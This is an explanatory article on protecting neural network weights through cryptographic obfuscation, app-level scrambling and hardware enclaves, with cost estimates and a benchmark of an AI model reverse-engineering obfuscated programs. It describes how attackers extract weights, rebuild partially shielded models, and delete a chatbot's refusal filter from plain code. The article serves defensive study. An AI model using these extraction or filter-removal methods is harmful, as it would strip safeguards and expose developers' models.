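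A further objection concerns natural functions rather than contrived ones. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), argue that an attacker will nearly always have some additional information, and that a useful definition of obfuscation must allow for it. For example, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another, containing the same key, for messages about recruiting. Each program is now additional information about the other. Similarly, a developer who released an obfuscated model and later an obfuscated update would give an attacker additional information about both.

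Under this stricter definition, Goldwasser and Kalai found many natural classes of functions that no obfuscator can protect. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues went further in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (2014). They showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no obfuscator can meet the stricter definition for any family of functions with "super-polynomial pseudo-entropy". Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker guarantee that the 2001 theorem does not rule out. A family has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if, for every polynomial p, there is some set of inputs on which no efficient algorithm can tell the function's answers from random data with at least p(n) bits of entropy. Pseudorandom functions have this property, and so do secure encryption schemes whose randomness comes from a pseudorandom function.

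In one version of the proof, the attacker's additional information is an encrypted bit. Decrypting it requires a sufficiently small circuit that computes the function's answers on those inputs. The obfuscated program is such a circuit, so an attacker who has it can decrypt the bit. Someone with black-box access can collect the answers but can't compress them into a small enough circuit, because they look too random.

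The stricter definition also fixes a practical weakness in the original, which requires that a simulator exist for each attacker but not that anyone can find it. Bitansky and colleagues point out that someone might break an obfuscated program in practice without showing how to get the same result from queries. They prove that security against attackers with additional information is equivalent to having one universal simulator that works for any attacker, given the attacker's code.

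It is unclear whether trained classifiers have the kind of pseudo-entropy that would make this result apply to them. Their labels on some set of inputs would have to appear to contain more information than a program the size of the obfuscated network could hold. Labels for ordinary photographs surely don't, since another good classifier could predict most of them, but labels for meaningless inputs such as random noise might be much harder to predict.

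The 2001 theorem still stands, and *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) cites it as showing that virtual-black-box obfuscation is impossible in general. As of late 2026, there seems to be no theorem showing that ordinarily trained networks can be obfuscated this way, or that they can't. A developer who claimed to have done it would need a new proof for a precisely defined family of networks.

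## What weaker guarantee is possible, and how does it apply to a neural network?

In the same 2001 paper, Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker goal that their theorem does not rule out. iO compares two obfuscated programs, whereas the virtual-black-box definition compares holding an obfuscated program with querying the original. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody who receives one of them in obfuscated form should be able to tell which one it was.

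### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm iO that takes a circuit C and a security parameter λ, a number that the developer can raise to make attacks harder. It must meet two conditions:

1. Functionality: iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
2. Indistinguishability: for every efficient attacker A there is a negligible function μ such that, for all circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function,

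|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ μ(λ).

The impossibility theorem does not apply to this definition because it involves no simulator and no queries. The 2001 attack extracts a secret from any code that computes the function. Given obfuscations of two equivalent circuits, the attack extracts the same secret from both, so it does not help anyone tell them apart.

An indistinguishability obfuscator may therefore reveal a secret, as long as it does so for every equivalent circuit. Barak and colleagues described one that goes through all circuits from the smallest upwards and outputs the first that computes the same function as the input circuit. It gives the same output for all equivalent circuits, so it meets the indistinguishability condition perfectly. But the smallest circuit for a password check compares each input bit with the password, and anyone could read the password off it.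 The search is also far too slow, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) gives an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator for a restricted kind of program, the ordered binary decision diagram. This is a flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order and branches on each. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and a fast algorithm can shrink any diagram of reasonable size to that form. Shrinking is thus a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator for such diagrams. The smallest diagram for a password check again reveals the password, but anyone holding a different diagram for the same check could shrink it and read the password too.

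### Why no obfuscator does better

Goldwasser and Rothblum turned this observation into a definition. An obfuscator O is "best-possible" if, for every efficient attacker L, there is an efficient algorithm S that satisfies the following condition. For any C₁ and C₂ that have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂). Anything an efficient attacker can learn from the obfuscated program could therefore also be learned efficiently from any equivalent program of the original's size.

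Every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator meets this definition. To prove this, let S obfuscate C₂ and run L on the result. Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable, L's outputs on them are too. S has to run the obfuscator, so the argument fails for slow obfuscators such as the exhaustive search. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove the converse, so the two definitions are equivalent for efficient obfuscators.

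The comparison covers only circuits of the same size as the original, whereas obfuscation usually makes a program larger. Suppose a program P has one million gates, and some rival obfuscator B turns it into a program B(P) with 50 million. To bring B(P) into the comparison, the developer can add 49 million gates to P that have no effect on its output. Call the padded program P⁺. It has the same size and function as B(P), so

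iO(P⁺) ≈ iO(B(P)),

where ≈ means that no efficient attacker can tell the two apart. Anyone who has B(P) can compute iO(B(P)) from it. So whatever an attacker can learn from iO(P⁺), they could also have learned from B(P).

The developer needs to know only how large B's output might be, not how B works, and B need not even have been invented. Padding makes the program to be obfuscated larger, and since nobody knows how large the best obfuscation of a given network would be, it is not obvious how much padding is enough.

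### When iO makes a model a black box

If a family of networks has a virtual-black-box obfuscator B, then iO with enough padding is also a virtual-black-box obfuscator for that family. For a network P with padded version P⁺, an attacker does about as well with iO(P⁺) as with iO(B(P)). Applying iO to B(P) and then running the attacker is itself an attack on B(P), and by assumption a simulator can match that attack using queries alone.

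If no such B exists, iO cannot provide black-box protection either, because iO would itself be such a B. iO therefore gives a family of networks black-box protection exactly when some obfuscator can. For password checks, suitable obfuscators exist under strong assumptions, so a padded password check under iO is safe under the same assumptions. For ordinary trained networks, nobody knows whether such an obfuscator exists. A developer who applied iO to an image classifier would have the best protection available for a program of that size, but would not know how strong it was.

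Some secrets are easier to assess individually. Take a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a₁₀₀₀·ReLU(w₁₀₀₀·x + b₁₀₀₀).

Suppose that during training the weights w₄₁₇ came to resemble one of the training photographs, and that the developer later switched this unit off by setting a₄₁₇ to 0. The unit no longer affects any output, but anyone with the plain weights can display w₄₁₇ as an image and see the photograph. A second network that is identical except that w₄₁₇ is all zeros computes the same function, and the two circuits can be padded to the same size. An attacker who receives an obfuscated copy of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, can guess which it is with probability at most 1/2 + μ/2. The same bound holds if a different photograph replaces the zeros, so the obfuscated network reveals nothing usable about the photograph through that unit.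 Goldwasser and Rothblum consider removing such leftover information an important purpose of obfuscation, and give embarrassing code comments and signs of bugs as other examples.

Traces of training that do affect the function, such as those that attackers use for membership inference, remain visible in the network's answers. The guarantee also requires the two networks to agree on every input. Two networks trained separately on the same data will disagree on some inputs, so the guarantee does not cover them, even if they agree on 99.99% of inputs.

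A harder case is a chatbot that works out an answer to every question and then uses a filter to replace dangerous answers with a refusal. Someone with the plain code can delete the filter. iO would prevent this if there were an equivalent circuit, no larger than the padded original, from which nobody could efficiently recover the dangerous answers. The developer would not need to be able to build that circuit, because the proof only requires that it exist. But perhaps every circuit of that size that gives the same harmless answers also contains the dangerous ones in recoverable form. Nobody knows which is true for a real language model.

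The same reasoning applies to adversarial examples, where iO avoids the weakness of the one-bit virtual black box. If attackers succeeded noticeably more often with iO(P⁺) than with iO(B(P)), anyone could tell the two apart by testing what the attackers found. So if some implementation of the network helps attackers find adversarial examples no more than queries do, the same is true of the iO version with enough padding. Again, nobody knows whether a trained network has such an implementation.

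### What iO rests on

The definition limits only efficient attackers because a stronger guarantee would have implausible consequences. Suppose an efficient obfuscator made equivalent circuits perfectly indistinguishable, even to someone with unlimited computing time. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that it would then provide short proofs that a logical formula has no solution. Take a formula φ, and another formula ψ of the same size that plainly has no solution. If φ has none either, both formulas are false on every input and therefore equivalent, so some random choices will make the obfuscator produce the same output from both. Those choices prove that φ has no solution, because if it had one, the two outputs would compute different functions and could not be identical. Most complexity theorists doubt that every unsolvable formula has a short proof. Allowing a small statistical difference between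 the two obfuscations leads to a similarly implausible conclusion.

iO must therefore rest on assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. Researchers proposed the first candidate in 2013, and for years each new construction came with new assumptions that its designers had made for the purpose. Cryptanalysts broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, gave the first construction for all circuits from assumptions that people had already studied for other reasons. There are four:

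- Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH) concerns two algebraic groups with a bilinear map, an operation that combines an element from each. In both groups, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ for random secret x and y cannot tell gˣʸ from a random power of g.
- Learning with errors (LWE) is the assumption about linear equations with small errors that the compute-and-compare obfuscator also uses.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields also concerns linear equations with errors. Here most equations are exactly right, but a few are off by a completely random amount. With ℓ unknowns, the fraction of wrong equations is 1/ℓ^δ for some δ between 0 and 1. For 10,000 unknowns and δ = 1/2, that is 1%.
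- The fourth assumption is that there is a very simple pseudorandom generator. It stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. With n = 10,000 and τ = 1/4, it would produce 100,000 bits.

The theorem needs all four problems to be subexponentially hard, meaning that they resist attackers whose running time grows like 2 to the power λᶜ, for some constant c > 0, which is faster than any polynomial.

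Earlier work had reduced iO to three of these assumptions and one missing component, a pseudorandom generator with a partly public seed. Its output had to be computable by polynomials of degree 2 in the private part of the seed, meaning that no term multiplies more than two private values. The simple generator in the fourth assumption generally needs a higher degree. Jain and colleagues publish its seed σ in the masked form sA + e + σ, where A is a public random matrix, s is secret and e is the sparse LPN error. LPN implies that this masked seed looks random. Subtracting sA gives the correct seed bits at almost all positions, because e is mostly zero. The private part of the new seed contains products of the entries of s, computed in advance to keep the degree down, and a short correction for the positions where e is not zero.

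Later constructions need only three assumptions, which Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) list in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* as LPN over large fields, a simple pseudorandom generator or a sparse version of LPN, and a relative of SXDH that also involves bilinear maps. In *Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) attack particular generators of the simple kind. The assumption could still hold, because it requires only that some generator of this kind is secure, but the attacks matter to anyone who has to choose one.

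The assumption about bilinear maps is the weak point, because a large quantum computer could recover x from gˣ. Someone who downloads an obfuscated model today can keep it until one exists, and the developer cannot recall it. The security proof would then no longer apply, although the attacker would not automatically have a way to recover the weights.

### Candidates meant to resist quantum computers

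Researchers would like to base iO on LWE alone, since no known quantum algorithm solves LWE efficiently. In August 2026, a possible fast quantum attack on a related problem alarmed cryptographers and seemed to put LWE's quantum resistance in doubt for about a week before the attack appeared to fail, according to the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*.

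Nobody has built iO from LWE alone. Most recent lattice-based candidates encrypt the circuit so that people can compute on it without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, so the obfuscator has to supply a hint that lets people decrypt the output and, ideally, nothing else. The designers then have to assume that LWE stays hard for someone who has the hint.

Many assumptions of this type have failed. Jain, Lin and colleagues broke one outright in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalysis of the Subspace Flooding Assumption for Post-Quantum iO*. Hsieh and colleagues report that two others fail for some specially chosen implementations. Such counterexamples are less damaging than a full attack, since the obfuscator may not use those implementations. But they show that the assumptions as stated are false, so a security proof that relies on them no longer guarantees anything.

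*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) uses matrix multiplications to replace a step that took a great deal of computation in earlier constructions. Its security argument relies on LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption. Evasive LWE is roughly the assumption that a certain kind of hint is harmless if the values it lets people compute already look random. In the private-coin version, the attacker cannot see some of the random choices used in the setup. For general circuits, the argument also needs an idealised model of a pseudorandom function. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (2025) gives a counterexample to all known variants of the private-coin assumption. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues also attack public-coin versions, which researchers had widely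 considered safer.

Earlier attacks exploited hints that did not look random on their own or that directly leaked the LWE errors. Hsieh and colleagues propose a replacement assumption whose hints avoid both weaknesses. They checked it against known attack methods and found none that applied. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) offer another candidate, based on a lattice problem called NTRU and a new variant of LWE. Both assumptions are recent and, given the record of their predecessors, do not yet warrant much trust.

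Another approach is to reduce the problem to a smaller one. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, show that if LWE is subexponentially hard, obfuscating pseudorandom functions in a suitable sense would be enough to give iO for all circuits. Nobody has yet obfuscated pseudorandom functions in this sense from standard assumptions. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (August 2026) notes that there is still no known construction that resists quantum attacks and rests on well-founded assumptions.

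### From network to circuit and back

iO works on Boolean circuits, whereas a neural network calculates with real numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues convert the network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. Their analysis covers a network f that takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It also uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steeply the score can change:

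|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖∞.

If L = 10, changing every input number by at most 0.01 changes the score by at most 0.1.

The first conversion keeps only the first k binary digits of each input number, then compiles the network's arithmetic into a circuit. With k = 16, the input 0.7 becomes 45,875/65,536, or about 0.699997. Truncation moves each number by less than 1/2ᵏ, so it changes the score by at most L/2ᵏ. For L = 10 and k = 16, the score changes by at most 10/65,536, or about 0.00015. The circuit's size is polynomial in n, k and the size of the network.

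The developer then applies iO to the circuit. This adds no error, because iO preserves the circuit's function exactly.

Converting the circuit back is harder because the first binary digit of a number jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore extract each digit with a steep ramp, which gives the right digit except when the input is very slightly above a point where some digit changes. To handle these exceptions, the new network runs the circuit on 2n + 1 copies of the input, each shifted a little further than the last, and outputs the median result. The ramps are so narrow that each of the n input numbers can make at most one copy wrong. At least n + 1 copies are therefore correct, so the median lies within the range of their results. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, n is 784, so the final network contains 1,569 copies of the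 obfuscated circuit, which adds to the already large amount of computation.

The shifted copies may fall into neighbouring steps of the input grid, so the error depends on how much the circuit's output varies between nearby inputs. For inputs at most 1/2ᵏ apart, the output varies by at most 3L/2ᵏ. The network's score changes by up to L/2ᵏ, and truncation adds an error of up to L/2ᵏ at each of the two inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the conversion back introduces an error of at most twice the variation in the circuit's output.

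| Step | Largest possible error | With L = 10 and k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Network to circuit | L/2ᵏ | 0.00015 |
| iO | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit to network | 6L/2ᵏ | 0.00092 |
| Whole procedure | 7L/2ᵏ | 0.00107 |

Suppose the original network gives a photograph a score of 0.93 for "stop sign" and a slightly altered copy a score of 0.40. The obfuscated network will score the first between 0.928 and 0.932 and the second between 0.398 and 0.402. If the threshold is 0.5, the obfuscated network still misclassifies the altered photograph. The two networks can classify an input differently only if the original's score is within about 0.001 of the threshold. Truncation does not remove the alteration, since a change of one shade in a pixel with 256 shades is about 257 steps on the 16-bit grid.

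Real networks may have much larger Lipschitz constants, but each extra bit of precision halves the error. To keep the total error below 0.001 with L = 1,000,000, the developer would need 33 bits per input number.

Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network does not weaken the security of iO, because anyone can apply the conversion. If an attacker could tell two of the final networks apart, they could also tell the two obfuscated circuits apart by converting them first. The recipient can read the final network's weights, but those weights describe the gates of the obfuscated circuit.

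The first conversion needs more care because its output is the circuit that iO protects. Reordering a network's hidden units does not change its function in exact arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so the order can affect the last digits of a sum. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units could then become circuits that disagree on a few inputs, and iO would not guarantee that the obfuscated circuit hides which network it came from. Exact arithmetic avoids this but requires longer numbers and a larger circuit.

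### Language models

A language model's input is already discrete because it consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kalavasis and colleagues represent each token as a string of bits with a single 1 in the position of that token and zeros elsewhere. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, the input has 50 million bits. The input doesn't need to be truncated, so the conversion needs no Lipschitz constant. Converting back is also simpler. The inputs are always exactly 0 or 1, so the network needs neither ramps nor shifted copies.

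The model's internal arithmetic and outputs still involve real numbers, so the developer has to choose a precision for them. If the circuit reproduces the original model's arithmetic, the obfuscated model gives exactly the same output for every prompt.

At each step, a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary outputs a probability for every token. A separate procedure picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs. As with a classifier's rounding step, the recipient sees all 50,000 probabilities unless the developer puts the choice of token inside the circuit. This is simple if the procedure always picks the most likely token. If it picks at random, the circuit needs random bits from outside, and a recipient who supplies them can try different bits until they get an answer they want.

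## Can a real model be obfuscated today?

Nobody can yet obfuscate a useful neural network with a cryptographic guarantee. Turning a network into a Boolean circuit is straightforward, but the circuit for even a small language model has about a trillion gates. Researchers have so far obfuscated only toy programs. Developers who put models on customers' devices scramble the files or use protected hardware instead. Both methods are fast enough to use, but they work only as long as attackers lack the right tools or equipment.

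### The size of the circuit

A language model with a billion weights is small by current standards. To produce one token, it multiplies each weight by some number and adds the product to a running total, which takes about 10⁹ multiplications and as many additions. Suppose the numbers are 8 bits long and the totals are 32 bits.

With AND, OR and NOT gates, a circuit that adds three bits (a full adder) takes 9 gates, and one that adds two bits (a half adder) takes 4. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders:

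64 + 48 × 9 + 8 × 4 = 528 gates.

Adding the product to a 32-bit total takes another 32 full adders, or 288 gates. That makes 816 gates for each weight, and for the whole model

10⁹ × 816 ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ gates,

or roughly a trillion per token. The weights are constants, so a good compiler could remove perhaps half of these gates. Sixteen-bit floating-point numbers would need several times more.

This count assumes that the model has kept its intermediate results for earlier tokens, as a server normally does. A circuit has no memory between runs, so with a 1,000-token input it has to process the whole text again for each new token, which takes about 10¹⁵ gates. The circuit could instead output its intermediate results for the recipient to feed back in on the next run. But those results are the internal states that obfuscation should hide, so the circuit would have to encrypt them before output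 and check that nobody had altered them when they were fed back in.

### What provable obfuscation costs

A 2017 benchmark timed one building block of lattice-based obfuscators, a method for computing on encoded bits. A tree of 1,023 NAND gates took 9.4 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds per gate. At that rate, a trillion gates would take nearly 300 years. Running many processors in parallel could shorten this, but a complete obfuscator also requires much more computation.

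Diamond iO, the lattice-based construction by Suegami and colleagues, removes one of the largest computations in earlier obfuscators. Like many obfuscators, it starts from functional encryption, in which the holder of a key for a circuit C can decrypt an encryption of x to get C(x) and nothing else. The recipient of an obfuscated program also needs encryptions of inputs they choose. In earlier constructions, the recipient builds each encryption one bit at a time. Each decryption produces a new encryption that contains one more bit of the input, so the whole encryption algorithm has to run inside the decryption, once for every input bit.

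In Diamond iO, the recipient gets two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. They multiply the matrices that match their input and use the product to get an encoding of the whole input. Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes this step at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. Decryption now takes up almost all the running time, and the matrix products take up less than 10⁻³¹ per cent.

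That percentage implies an enormous total. Suppose that all the matrix products together took one nanosecond, which is far less than they would really need. Since 10⁻³¹ per cent is a fraction of 10⁻³³, one evaluation of the obfuscated program would take more than

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³³ = 10²⁴ seconds,

or over two million times the age of the universe. The saving is real, but it comes in a step that no longer matters much.

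Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, came to a similar conclusion in an essay on 29 June 2026. Unchained reports that he called the running time of current schemes "literally galactic" and said that with conservative parameters, the expected running time is longer than the lifetime of the universe. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography's Ultimate Challenge* explains that the leading constructions stack several advanced kinds of encryption and often run one inside another, so their computational overheads multiply.

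Buterin was nevertheless hopeful, and compared obfuscation to zk-SNARKs around 2010. zk-SNARKs are short proofs that a computation was done correctly, which reveal nothing else about it, and they have since come into practical use. According to the Turkish news report *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi*, Buterin thought that optimising the lattice-based schemes could eventually bring running times down to a day on a powerful graphics card. Getting there from 10²⁴ seconds would require a further speedup of about 10¹⁹ times.

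### What researchers have built

Suegami belongs to Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation that is trying to make iO practical. Zero Knowledge's newsletter post *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could list all its outputs by hand.

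The early prototype did even less than this. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) reports that it encrypted a fixed key rather than the whole circuit and supported only linear operations on encrypted data. The team could not prove one component secure, had not yet implemented the step that turns the restricted obfuscator into full iO, and thought its parameters might be too optimistic. The new matrix step, however, worked exactly as in the theory.

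*Machina iO*, the roadmap from the foundation's research group PSE, set the team a much more ambitious goal for 2026: to obfuscate and run a program with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter. A table of such a program's outputs would have at least 2⁶⁴ rows, too many to write out, so this would be the first practical iO for a program that needs it. Under another version of the roadmap, a concrete estimate of the hardware and time required would also meet the goal. The larger input needs a procedure that keeps errors from building up, which that version lists as not yet implemented. In late August 2026 the newest article on obfuscation on the PSE blog was from May and concerned decryption keys for particular circuits. As of early December there seems to be no public report that the team has obfuscated a program with 64 input bits.

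A 64-bit input would still be small for a neural network. A 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 shades of grey takes 6,272 bits, and 1,000 tokens take at least 16,000 bits.

### How small an obfuscated program could be

Better constructions might reduce today's overhead, but Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that some overhead is unavoidable for general circuits with many output bits, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. If a circuit has s gates, an efficient obfuscator must sometimes add on the order of s/log s more. For a trillion gates, log₂ s is about 40, so s/log s is about 25 billion, or 2.5% of the original. The theorem involves an unspecified constant, so the true minimum could be smaller or larger.

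The proof shows that an obfuscator with less overhead could break hash functions that should be secure. A random string x has a hash H(x) that is slightly shorter than x, so many strings share it. Lu and colleagues encode the puzzle "find a string with this hash" as a function F. Anyone with a solution can write a small circuit for F, and anyone with a circuit for F that is close to the smallest possible can extract a solution from it.

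Someone who knows x can write such a circuit, obfuscate it and extract a solution from the result, if the obfuscator adds so few gates that the circuit stays small enough for extraction. Obfuscation hides which solution was used to write the circuit, so the extracted solution will usually be a different string with the same hash, which is supposed to be infeasible to find.

This lower bound does not rule out obfuscating a model, because 2.5% more gates would hardly matter. Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier method whose obfuscated program is about twice as long as the original, plus an amount that does not depend on the original's length. In theory, then, an obfuscated model need not be much larger than the original. In practice, the added amount can be enormous, and even a compact program can take extremely long to run.

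Many chatbots look things up in a large collection of documents, and a developer might want to obfuscate only the chatbot and let it read the documents from an ordinary database. Lu and colleagues also show that, under the same assumption about NP, no general obfuscator can do this while keeping the obfuscated program's size independent of the database. The result holds even if the obfuscator can read the whole database first.

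### Obfuscating only the last step

A developer might avoid obfuscating the model itself. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a design for confidential programs on Ethereum that obfuscates only a single fixed circuit. The rest relies on fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and on succinct proofs called SNARKs.

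The same idea could apply to a neural network. The developer would give the customer encrypted weights, and the customer would run the encrypted model on their own input and get an encrypted answer. The customer would also produce a short proof that the answer came from running that model correctly. The obfuscated circuit would contain the decryption key and decrypt the answer only if the proof is valid. Without the proof, a customer could submit the encrypted weights instead of an answer and have the circuit decrypt them.

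The obfuscated circuit would then stay the same size however large the model was. But the customer would still have to evaluate the trillion gates per token under FHE and prove that they had done so correctly, both of which are much slower than ordinary computation. According to Suegami and Bottazzi, the pieces still missing include practical ways to prove FHE computations and to check SNARKs inside the obfuscated circuit.

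Recent cryptanalysis may also make lattice-based designs slower. Designers often speed them up by replacing plain LWE with ring LWE, whose equations have extra structure. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems faster than other known methods, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that the result affects ring LWE and the efficient FHE schemes that rely on it, but not plain LWE. A cautious designer might therefore have to give up some of the speed that ring LWE provides.

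Buterin responded by calling for backup alternatives, and named local mixing as one of two existing examples. *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, describes this method, which makes many small random changes to a circuit, each of which preserves the circuit's function. They compare the process to heating a physical system until it loses all trace of its initial arrangement. Local mixing does not use lattices, so progress against lattice problems would not directly threaten it, but cryptographers have studied it far less than LWE.

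### Scrambling models on phones

Many phone apps contain neural networks, and anyone can unpack an app and take out the model file. Google's TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a widely used format for such files, does not let users compute gradients. That gives little protection, because attackers can read the layers and weights from the file and rebuild the model in a format that supports gradients.

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool that makes these files hard to read. It changes the model file and the software library that runs it together, so that the two still produce the right answers. The tool combines five transformations:

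- It replaces the name of each layer with a random string. A convolution layer might become "Tozwyu", for example, and the library gets a matching function with that name.
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code.
- It disguises the structure of the network that the file describes.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds false layers that have no effect on the answer.

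Zhou and colleagues tested the tool on ten models. It defeated the leading tools for reading and attacking such files, including converters that rebuild a model in another format and a method that searches the internet for a similar public model. The obfuscated models ran at about the same speed and took up 20% more storage, a very small overhead compared with that of provable obfuscation.

These tests show that tools made for ordinary model files fail on files in an unfamiliar format, but not that an attacker who knows about the format would fail. When the app runs, the library has to skip the false layers, load the true weights and multiply by them, all on a device that the attacker controls. The attacker can therefore leave the file alone and observe the library as it runs.

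Mingyi Zhou and others later carried out this attack themselves. In *DynaMO* (2024), they recorded what obfuscated models did as they ran, and recovered 98.76% of the weights. They then proposed a defence that never restores the original weights, even in memory. It applies a secret linear transformation to one layer and cancels it in another. If the two layers multiply by matrices A and B in turn, with nothing in between, the app can store MA and BM⁻¹ for some secret invertible matrix M, because

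(BM⁻¹)(MA)x = BAx.

This hides the original numbers, but for many purposes the attacker does not need them. The scrambled matrices are the weights of a working network that computes the same function. If the attacker can extract that network, they can fine-tune it or use its gradients to search for adversarial examples. The gradient of an output with respect to the input depends only on the function, so it is the same for every choice of M.

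White-box cryptography, a related field, also has a discouraging record. Its designers try to hide a secret key inside encryption software that runs on an attacker's machine. The first scheme appeared in 2002, and in 2016 the cryptographer Andrey Bogdanov observed that attackers had broken every scheme published since.

### AI models as reverse engineers

Ordinary code obfuscation has worked partly because undoing it takes an expert a long time. AI models could shorten that time. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could recover an eight-character password from a small compiled program. The researchers produced 22 versions of the program, 21 of them with the academic obfuscator Tigress. Two runs hung, which left 20 results.

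| Version of the program | Completed runs | Passwords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not obfuscated | 1 | 1 |
| One transformation | 6 | 4 |
| A pair of transformations | 6 | 3 |
| Heavy combinations | 7 | 0 |

Successful runs cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83. The researchers then took six of the obfuscated versions the model had solved and applied the same transformations at their most aggressive settings. The model solved all six again, although one cost 4.5 times as much as before.

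Among transformations used alone, the hardest for the model was one that keeps the program's code encoded and generates the real instructions only while the program runs. The model identified this mechanism but could not recover the constants it needed to find the password. When the program had two nested layers of simulated processors, the model worked out the outer layer but used most of its budget doing so.

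The same model could also write obfuscation. With its help, the researchers wrapped the password program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each of which required a piece of the previous layer to open. The finished program ran in about 55 milliseconds. The model identified how the scheme worked but reached the $10 limit before opening every layer. In another design, they scattered the password check across 20 of 3,000 similar functions. The model solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, but failed on an improved version after about 46 minutes and $8.83.

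These failures are only limited evidence that obfuscation would protect a model on a customer's device. The researchers allowed only static analysis, so Claude could read the program but not run it. Someone with a local copy could run it and get through the 100,000 layers in a fraction of a second. Elastic Security Labs expects defences of this sort to weaken as AI agents gain tools for running programs, and stronger models have come out since April. However, the test program was tiny, so we can infer little from this one benchmark about how quickly AI could reverse-engineer a large app with a network inside.

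Developers can still raise an attacker's costs in this way, which may be enough to deter someone who wants to extract thousands of models automatically for a few dollars each. It is much less useful for a valuable model, because one patient attacker can extract it and share it with everyone else.

### Enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, protects a model with hardware. The processor sets aside an area of memory, encrypts it and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. The processor also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement about the code running inside the enclave. This is called attestation. A developer can send the weights in encrypted form and release the decryption key only after checking the signed statement. The customer's machine then runs the model, but the customer sees only inputs and outputs.

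If the whole model runs inside the enclave and the enclave is not breached, the customer has only black-box access. The main drawback is speed. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times on users' devices, where enclaves usually cannot use the graphics processor. Many designs therefore keep only a few layers in the enclave and run the rest on the graphics processor, where the customer can read them.

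Zhang and colleagues tested the existing designs of this kind and found them much less safe than their designers had believed. Many models are fine-tuned from public ones, so an attacker can copy the exposed layers, fill the gaps with the public model's corresponding layers, and train the result on the real model's answers. Zhang and colleagues proposed a design that separates the private weights from the public ones before training and puts all the private ones in the enclave. They report that it protects the model as well as shielding all of it would, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial designs.

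Other designs scramble the weights before they leave the enclave and undo the effect of the scrambling inside it. The scrambling has to be simple to be fast. It might shuffle the rows of a weight matrix and multiply each by a secret number. But each row still points in the same direction, or in the opposite direction if the secret number is negative. Suppose a row has 4,096 entries and fine-tuning has moved it by 2% of its length. The cosine of the angle between the scrambled row and the same row in the public model is then about 0.9998 in absolute value, compared with typically around 0.016 for two unrelated rows. An attacker can therefore match nearly every row to its original, undo the shuffling and estimate the secret multipliers from the row lengths.

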